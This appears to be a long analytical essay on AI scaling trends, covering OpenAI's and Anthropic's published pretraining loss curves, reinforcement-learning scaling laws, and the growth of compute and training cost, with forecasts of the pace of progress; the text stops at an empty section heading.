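Nearly all of the improvement in loss came in two bursts. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart, and then hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

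*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had published, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The first line averages an early drop and a long plateau, so 0.022 a year doesn't describe any period well. The second line covers only nine months. METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. The Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate nearly as much over the same months.

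Pachocki argues for watching loss because new abilities have appeared as it fell. In the examples KIberblick lists from him, fluent conversation came at GPT-3.5's loss, usable step-by-step reasoning at GPT-4's, and large gains in computer security and mathematics below 0.8. At about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread at OpenAI. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The past examples were matched to loss levels after the fact, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

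Going from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent fitted rate but almost three years at the earlier one. Whether the recent rate can last depends on what caused it.

### Anthropic's curve

机器之心 also reports the figures behind Kaplan's chart.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
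| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean its models predict text three times as well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of code is 76. The loss per token is 0.76 if the passage is split into 100 tokens and 0.38 if it is split into 200, although the model predicts the whole passage equally well. Token counts would have to differ by a factor of 3.2 to explain the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra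 and Fable 5.2, so the test texts probably differ too. Pachocki warned that each company measures on its own data.

Percentage changes in loss are easier to compare, because a constant difference in token size cancels out. Anthropic's loss fell by about 6% a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between April and September 2026, it fell at about 13% a year among released models, or 18% if the November internal model is used as the end point. OpenAI's two fitted lines correspond to declines of roughly 2% and 19% a year.

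Both companies therefore improved faster in 2026, and OpenAI had been improving much more slowly before then. Part of Anthropic's improvement probably comes from model size, because the three Sonnets are mid-sized models and Fable is built on the largest base model of the current range. The identical losses of the three Sonnets suggest that Anthropic did little or no new pretraining between them.

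### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

One explanation is that OpenAI cleared a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary research gains together, and then used the computing capacity that had built up for a few larger runs in quick succession.

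The timing fits gw's account, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates. gw presents the account as the null hypothesis, not as certain, and argues that METR should have included it. It would explain why OpenAI's plateau was so flat and its break so sharp. Anthropic's curve, which came out after gw wrote, is harder to explain, because OpenAI's own troubles cannot account for a speed-up at another company unless both were waiting for something they shared, such as new data centres.

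Better algorithms and data are another possible explanation for the improvement. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability, which makes a run's total compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss. His colleague Sam McCandlish has said that most 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is some evidence for this view. Compute figures for the earlier Claude models would strengthen that evidence, because the improvement could then be divided between compute and methods.

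Open models allow a direct test at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, combining published training recipes with public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. At the top budget, using 2025 data instead of 2019 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, and multiplying them gives a combined saving of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

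The better datasets were larger and more carefully chosen. GPT-2's training text in 2019 was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 developers could use scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model.

Patel and Han warn against applying their result directly to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, so filtering helps it more than it would help a large one. Many changes to model design also help mainly by keeping very long training runs on very large clusters stable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

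Gains of this kind accumulate steadily, so they cannot produce a sudden break by themselves. Either OpenAI held the gains back and then used them together, which is gw's account, or progress on methods sped up in 2026. Patel and Han's data stop in 2025, so they cannot show which happened.

### Does the curve measure pretraining in general?

Toby Ord, who made the pessimistic case in *The Scaling Paradox*, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, partly because OpenAI tested its models only on code, and newer models train with more emphasis on code. Patel and Han avoided this problem in their own study. They did not compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because that comparison isn't fair between models trained on different data.

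The effect could be large. If a developer triples the share of code in its training text, the model trains on three times as many code tokens for the same compute. If only code helps a model predict code, the data exponent from Epoch AI's corrected Chinchilla fit implies that the part of the excess loss due to limited data would shrink by a third. Raschka, who reads OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, also lists the amount of code in the mix among the unglamorous choices behind future gains.

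Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against the objection. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the losses of their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous data. All the test data was newer than the models' training data, and he adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his predictions of the models' index scores hardly depended on which mix he used. He concludes that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

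This answers part of Ord's worry. Ivanov's models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and size differences that large will by themselves make losses on all kinds of text rise and fall together. A change in one company's training mix could still bend its loss curve on code by a tenth without weakening that correlation much. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose.

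A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also distort the loss figures. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for it. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, and larger vocabularies tend to split the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o was a bigger advance on GPT-4 than the table shows, and part of the plateau is a result of the tokenizer change. The drop after GPT-5.2 would remain, unless the tokenizer changed again.

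OpenAI also admits that its held-out data is small. That makes the level of the curve uncertain, but it matters less for differences between models, since every model was tested on the same code. Choices late in training can also affect loss. Kaplan says that how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, and extra training objectives, can worsen a model's loss without weakening the finished product.

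These objections don't make it likely that the 2026 decline is entirely an artefact. The drop from about 0.90 to 0.76 is large compared with the earlier changes, it continued over several models, and Anthropic found a milder version of it with a different tokenizer. The factor of seven is much less certain, because it depends on how flat the plateau really was.

### Why a curve against time is not a cost curve

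Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay will put a flat stretch into Anthropic's curve of loss against date, but it will not change the compute needed to reach a given loss. Similarly, a company that doubles its budget will make loss fall faster over time even if the compute needed to reach each loss stays the same.

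The plot against training FLOP that Raschka asked for would help, but each point would still come from a different year's methods, as with the ImageNet records. A developer would also need to publish the losses of smaller models trained with the same recipe. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company that makes such forecasts has very probably trained these smaller models already.

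The unknown floor on the loss is just as serious a problem. Pachocki concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go on this code, and that a small improvement near the floor would be a big advance. The table covers the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 under four assumed floors. It uses the rule from the Chinchilla fits that compute grows as the sixth power of 1/(loss − floor).

| Assumed irreducible loss | Excess loss, GPT-4o | Excess loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Implied growth in effective compute |
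|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.604 | 0.461 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.404 | 0.261 | 14 times |
| 0.60 | 0.304 | 0.161 | 45 times |
| 0.65 | 0.254 | 0.111 | 140 times |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the lowest estimate of algorithmic savings in the previous section was 2.7-fold a year. Even at fourfold and 2.7-fold a year, the two trends together would multiply effective compute by about 380 in the two and a half years between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more than any figure in the table.

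On these assumptions, the 2026 drop is consistent with the long-run trends. OpenAI would have fallen behind them for two years and then caught up at least part of the way, much as gw supposes. But the sixth power comes from other text and much smaller models. The coupled formula of Videau and colleagues implied a power of nearly 10 on one of its grids. With a power of 10, the figure in the last row of the table would be about 4,000 times, and the same drop would be evidence of real acceleration. The published losses are not enough to choose between these readings, because they give neither the exponent nor the floor.

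Loss does not register reinforcement learning either, so GPT-4o and o3 have nearly identical losses despite very different abilities.

### Compute and dollars

The cost of training has grown much more slowly than the number of operations. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for leading models since 2016, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up. This cost grew about 2.4-fold a year, with a range of 2.0 to 3.1, and on that trend the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. When development costs were included for a few of the models, chips and research staff were the two largest items, and energy made up only 2–6% of the total.

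Set beside growth in compute of 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the figures look like this:

| Years | Growth in training compute | Growth in cost | Growth in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 91 times | 14 times | 6.6 times |
| 5 | 1,800 times | 80 times | 23 times |

The last column mostly reflects cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimated in the same period that AI chips gained about 30% a year in performance per dollar for a given number format. That accounts for a factor of 1.3 in the yearly 1.9 and leaves a factor of about 1.4. Shorter number formats probably explain much of the remainder, because a chip performs many more operations per second on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers than on the 32-bit numbers that were once standard. Some of it may arise only because the two trends cover different years and different sets of models.

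At any given time, dollars are roughly proportional to FLOP, so if compute follows a sixth-power law, so does cost. As operations get cheaper, the whole cost curve shifts down but keeps its shape. Under the sixth power, halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute. A developer who takes five years to make that improvement, while operations become 23 times cheaper, pays only about 2.8 times as much.

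These trends describe the period up to 2024, and at least one leading company has since departed from them. If compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in early 2023, the largest runs of early 2026 would have used 1.3–2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a tenth of that. The GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by a large factor, and other developers may have stayed closer to the trend.

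Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, if AI research keeps becoming more productive. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower legal threshold, 10^25 FLOP, to define which developers count as large. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The FLOP and dollar figures for a final training run therefore cover a shrinking share of the compute and money spent on developing a frontier model.

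## Does compute spent on reinforcement learning follow the same curve?

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which have almost the same pretraining loss, to reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining has had scaling laws since 2020, but RL for language models had nothing comparable until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to measure how RL results grow with compute.

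### A pass rate instead of a loss

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer for every token, and researchers can compare models of any size by their loss on the same text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. In Khatri and colleagues' main experiments, the model writes 16 solutions to a math problem, and a program checks whether each final answer is right. The training algorithm compares each solution's score with the average of the 16, then makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely.

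Success here is measured by the pass rate, the share of solutions that are correct. Like benchmark accuracy, the pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising as a power of compute. It also depends, as accuracy does, on which problems the model is given.

How much a model can learn from a problem depends on how often the model already solves it. If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average, so the algorithm has nothing to adjust. This almost never happens when the model solves a problem half the time, but at a pass rate of 1% or 99% it happens about 85% of the time. Progress should therefore be slow while most problems are too hard, fastest in the middle, and slow again once most are easy.

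### The S-curve

Khatri and colleagues held 1,000 problems out of training and fitted the pass rate on them with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This shape was chosen because power-law fits were less stable.

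The two shapes are closer than they look. Rearranging the formula gives

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/M)^B

so the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still available grows as a fixed power of compute. Well past M, the remaining gap A − R shrinks in proportion to C^(−B). This is the same form as the law for excess loss, with the ceiling in place of the irreducible loss.

The exponents are very different, though. In a comparison that held the ceiling fixed, B was 2.01 for the full training recipe, whereas excess loss in pretraining falls as roughly the 1/6 power of compute. The table shows the compute each exponent would require, as a multiple of M.

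| Share of the possible gain | Compute if B = 2 | Compute if B = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 730 |
| 90% | 3 | 530,000 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 47 million |

This comparison unfairly favors RL, which appears to need very little compute. More compute in these experiments means more passes over the same problems with a model of the same size. The best recipe had a success-rate ceiling of 0.61 with an 8-billion-parameter model, so on the fitted curve, further RL would never bring that model's failure rate below 39%. The compute required goes to infinity as the failure rate approaches that limit, as it does in the Chinchilla formula when total loss approaches its minimum.

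Further progress therefore requires a higher ceiling. In early tests, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though this made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place. Allowing the model about 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 slowed early learning but raised the ceiling, as did training on more problems at a time. So a method that does worse in a small test can do better in a large one, as with the pretraining methods that have steeper curves.

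Model size matters most, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover this work. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. But a larger model needs more pretraining compute, so the pretraining law still matters. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a formula that combines pretraining compute, model size and RL data.

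Their curves did forecast the longer runs closely. For the smaller model, they fitted results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted results up to 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to only two to three times the compute used for fitting, whereas Marin's pretraining forecast covered a 300-fold increase.

The compute axis is also flawed because it counts GPU-hours, as the hardware burden does, so B depends partly on how busy the chips are. Khatri and colleagues improved B substantially by letting the chips that write solutions keep working while other chips update the model. This saves developers GPU time, but it doesn't show how many operations the learning itself requires.

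### Better models with the same loss

Kaplan argues against using loss alone to limit AI development, partly because some models with matching losses differ in ability. The table lists the figures that 机器之心 reports from his article beside scores that Epoch AI published a year earlier. Anthropic uses an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Losses can be compared only within one company.

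| Model | Loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. The Claude models gained 10.5 points on Anthropic's version in eight months with no change in loss. That is about 16 points a year, as fast as the whole frontier was improving at the time.

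These gains reflect other changes as well as RL. Epoch AI scored o1 and o3 at their high-effort settings and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning, so part of each gain comes from the compute the models used to answer questions. Developers may also have improved the examples they used in the later stages of training.

Ivanov tried to measure the effect across many developers by predicting the index scores of his 19 open-weight reasoning models from the loss of each model's base version and its release date. These two variables explained 90% of the variance in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so 52% of that pace came without any improvement in loss.

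The release date in this regression captures everything except loss that changed over 18 months, including more RL compute, better RL methods, longer answers and any training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others, which would inflate the 6.9 points. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

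### What the gains cost

RL at first accounted for a small share of training compute. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

Growth this fast adds little to total training compute only while RL is a small share of it. If a developer starts at DeepSeek's 3.75% and keeps pretraining compute fixed, ten times as much RL raises the total by about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. From then on, RL accounts for nearly all training compute, and each further improvement multiplies the total by about as much as the RL curve alone implies.

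Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that performance improves much more slowly with RL compute than with pretraining compute. OpenAI published two charts for o1, one plotting accuracy against training compute and the other against the compute used to answer. Ord judged the training line to be about half as steep, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute used to answer would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He estimated that a gain like that of a full GPT generation, which takes about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take about a million times as much RL compute.

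Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison of RL and pretraining compute. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart on the index, or about one unit on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Llama models gain 0.39 of those units from ten times the training compute, which is worth about 9 points. From o1 to o3, more than ten times the RL compute added 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 on Anthropic's version. At those rates, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would take 30 to 130 times the RL compute. Ord's figures imply about 1,000 times.

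The check supports Ord's conclusion that RL scales worse. It probably understates the difference, because RL compute grew by more than a factor of ten and some of o3's gain may have come from better methods. But two models are very thin evidence, and Ord's estimate describes one company's early recipe on one mathematics exam, where accuracy follows an S-curve anyway. The experiments with Scout suggest that the same RL compute improves a larger model more, so a developer who increases pretraining and RL together should see larger gains than Ord's figure for RL alone implies.

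### Faster progress since 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI links both changes to the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of RL.

The index began to accelerate an estimated five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. By then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 132, five points above GPT-4 Turbo, without the long reasoning that o1 introduced. Either the estimated date is several months too early or something other than RL started the acceleration. The contrast is clearer when non-reasoning models are counted separately. Epoch AI finds that after the first reasoning models came out, the frontier advanced by 14 points a year,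 while non-reasoning models improved by 6.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend curves on four measures of capability and judged each by how well it predicted later models. On the index, the time horizon and a composite of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

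The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change could have gone undetected. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. One would expect this pattern if RL caused the acceleration. It also suggests that the acceleration was weaker in work that is hard to check.

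Longer reasoning, heavier RL and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, so we cannot use the trend lines to separate the effect of RL from the effects of the other two.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looks at the rate of improvement company by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Many observers attribute this to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the same gain from large-scale RL, reaching Anthropic later. If so, each company's pace doubled only once, which is much weaker evidence of runaway progress than two successive doublings would be. Timing alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because agents were also improving quickly in late 2025.

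In 2026 the mismatch between loss and the index reversed. Cotra and Denain found a sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, but neither the index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation proposed in a METR research note of 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. According to the note, models differ both in the quality of the base model, which loss measures, and in how well they use additional output tokens. Both capability indices let a model write as much as it needs, so an improvement in either raises its score.

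If this is right, OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 gained mainly by making better use of long answers while loss stayed flat. In 2026 the base models improved quickly, and the gains from longer answers may have slowed enough to keep the total gain on trend. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. A direct test would compare the same models at several fixed answer lengths.

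### Trading training compute for thinking time

Inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, can replace some training compute. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep a solution that passes a check. If each try succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated tries help only where a correct answer is easy to recognise.

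In his Hex experiments, Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a player cut the compute it spent searching through moves by about a factor of 15 and stay equally strong, until the search had shrunk to almost nothing. Ord's reading of the o1 charts implies a worse rate, with each hundredfold increase in RL compute replacing only a tenfold increase in inference compute.

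Even at Ord's rate, heavy RL can reduce total compute, because a developer trains a model once and runs it for every user. Suppose a developer has spent 10^24 FLOP on RL and expects to spend 10^26 FLOP on inference over the model's life. At constant accuracy, inference compute is inversely proportional to the square root of RL compute, so the total is lowest when RL uses half as much compute as inference. Reaching that point means raising RL compute about 14-fold, to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which cuts inference to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and the total by about 60%.

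The saving would be smaller in practice because many questions are easy and need little reasoning. The exchange rate may also change with training. If METR's hypothesis holds, better training teaches a model to get more from each additional token, so a rate measured on o1 could be far off for a 2026 model.

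## What does the cost curve imply for the pace of progress?

A cost curve relates performance to compute and leaves out time. To forecast the pace of progress, we also need to know how fast effective compute grows. Suppose excess loss falls as C^(−0.15), close to the published Chinchilla fit, where C is effective compute. If C grows by a factor G each year, each year multiplies excess loss by G^(−0.15). In logarithms:

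yearly fall in log excess loss = 0.15 × yearly growth in log effective compute

Steady progress on this scale requires effective compute to grow by a constant factor every year. A developer who instead adds a constant amount each year, going from one unit of compute to two, then three, then four, cuts excess loss by 10% in the first year, 6% in the second and 4% in the third.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three a year, both round numbers near the long-run trends, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If developers stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper, and effective compute would grow 4.2-fold. The last two columns of the table use the gain in Meta's Llama family, about 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold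 increase in compute.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Excess loss after a year | Gain on the index | Time horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 0.69 of its starting value | 10 points | 4.7 times as long |
| 4.2 times | 0.81 of its starting value | 6 points | 2.4 times as long |

Freezing budgets therefore slows progress to a little under 60% of its former speed. The index has gained 15 points a year since April 2024, which would take roughly 40-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Fourfold growth in compute and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic savings would together supply that. On those figures, progress under frozen budgets would still match the 12-fold row of the table. The agreement with the index's actual gains is weak support for the tenfold guess, because that guess itself draws on benchmark gains.

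The same 12-fold growth looks like a slowdown, steady progress or an acceleration depending on the measure. From a starting value of 1, excess loss falls by 0.31 in the first year, 0.21 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The index rises by 10 points every year, and the time horizon grows by more minutes each year than the year before.

### Unaffordable or only slow?

Thompson and colleagues drew the most pessimistic conclusion from the steep curve. The compute used by leading systems had grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, far faster than chips improved. Using their polynomial fit, they estimated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would cost about $10^11 at 2020 prices, compared with $10^6 for the best model of the time.

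That projection holds hardware and methods fixed. The growth model lets both improve. With algorithms saving 2.2-fold a year, as Thompson and colleagues estimated, and chips improving 1.4-fold, a fixed budget buys about three times as much effective compute each year. At that rate, it would cover the missing factor of 10^5 in a little over ten years, and the factor of 10^14 needed for the 1% target in about 29 years.

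Thompson and colleagues doubted that such help would arrive on time. Specialised chips face diminishing returns, and methods for compressing networks had cut computation by factors of only two to eight, mostly in running a finished model. Automated searches for efficient designs themselves take a lot of computing. They also suspected that better algorithms might help less at the cutting edge than behind it, or might take more compute to find. The last possibility matters most for later forecasts, because the two sources of effective compute would then slow down together.

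### How long can compute keep growing?

If compute grows fourfold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold, spending has to grow almost threefold. Even at the lower measured rate of 2.4-fold a year, a single training run would cost a trillion dollars around 2035. Growth in spending must slow well before then unless AI brings in enormous revenue.

So far revenue has kept up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He expected the rate to fall if Anthropic could no longer take market share from OpenAI, as it had been doing. He also reported that the price of renting compute, which had fallen by about 30% a year, had just risen by 30% in four months. If chips stay scarce, a fixed budget will no longer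 buy more operations each year, and the factor of 1.4 drops out of the calculation.

Physical limits may come before financial ones. In 2024 Epoch AI examined electric power, chip production, data and signal delays between chips, and judged that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 would reach about 3 × 10^29 by early 2030, so the forecast allows the trend to continue until roughly the end of the decade. Text is a separate constraint, because fourfold growth in compute doubles the text required each year when parameters and training tokens grow equally.

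### Time horizons when compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues used their power law to work out how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon. In their model, algorithms improve through experiments that use compute, and ideas get harder to find over time. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows the horizon's growth through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If the growth rate of all research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

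The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a model that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one with 80% reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after 2028.

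The forecast depends on a single ratio, past horizon growth divided by past compute growth, which has not held steady. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year) on METR's original estimate, but every 3.5 months or so (about tenfold a year) among recent models. Unless research compute also began to grow twice as fast, something other than compute sped up horizon growth.

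The dates also look too late. Todd used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's test. A working month of about 170 hours is two doublings longer, so models would reach it in mid-2027 at the old pace of seven months per doubling. But Naam's comparison found that horizons inferred from an index can far exceed what models achieve in real work, so Todd's estimate could be several doublings too high. The prediction that slower compute growth means slower progress is easier to defend than the dates.

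### Will cheap models catch up?

Diminishing returns also affect the distance between rich and poor developers. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare two developers who each start with a $1,000 training budget, or about 10^20 FLOP. Loss follows a Chinchilla-type law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Both developers benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, while the other holds its spending at $1,000. The equations for the two developers give the following results.

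| Years | Excess loss, fixed budget | Excess loss, growing budget | Gap | Leader's spending relative to the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 45 times |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 580 times |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 340,000 times |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then closes, because the leader is running out of excess loss to remove while the other developer still has plenty left. With the shallower exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

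Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the leader will eventually have little advantage in capability, but this depends on measuring the gap as a difference rather than a ratio. The ratio of the other's excess loss to the leader's grows by 22% every year indefinitely, and reaches about seven after ten years. If the time horizon grows as the 0.45 power of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues found within model families, the leader's horizon is almost six times as long as the other's after three years and about 300 times as long after ten.

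Even the gap in loss may not be negligible. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, so it rises from 13 tokens when the gap peaks to 30 tokens, or a sentence or two, after ten years.

Some evidence favours convergence. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price range, $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro had converged quickly. They attribute this to the price of running models, which falls at least ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times as large each year, and under the equal split a model that size takes 81 times the training compute. When they compared models by number of parameters instead, the gap was constant or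 widening, though they call those data inconclusive.

Scores on any bounded measure, such as MMLU-Pro, must eventually converge, however fast the leader scales. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the distinction between bounded and unbounded measures central, and extends the argument to the compute a model uses while answering. Elo ratings and time horizons have no maximum in principle, but extra answering compute alone soon stops raising them, so performance gaps caused only by differences in that compute also close.

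The model also assumes that both developers use the same algorithms. Mertens and colleagues found that developers' compute efficiency varies 41-fold, and secret methods would keep the poorer developer behind for longer. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that predicting human text does not require.

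### AI systems that do the research

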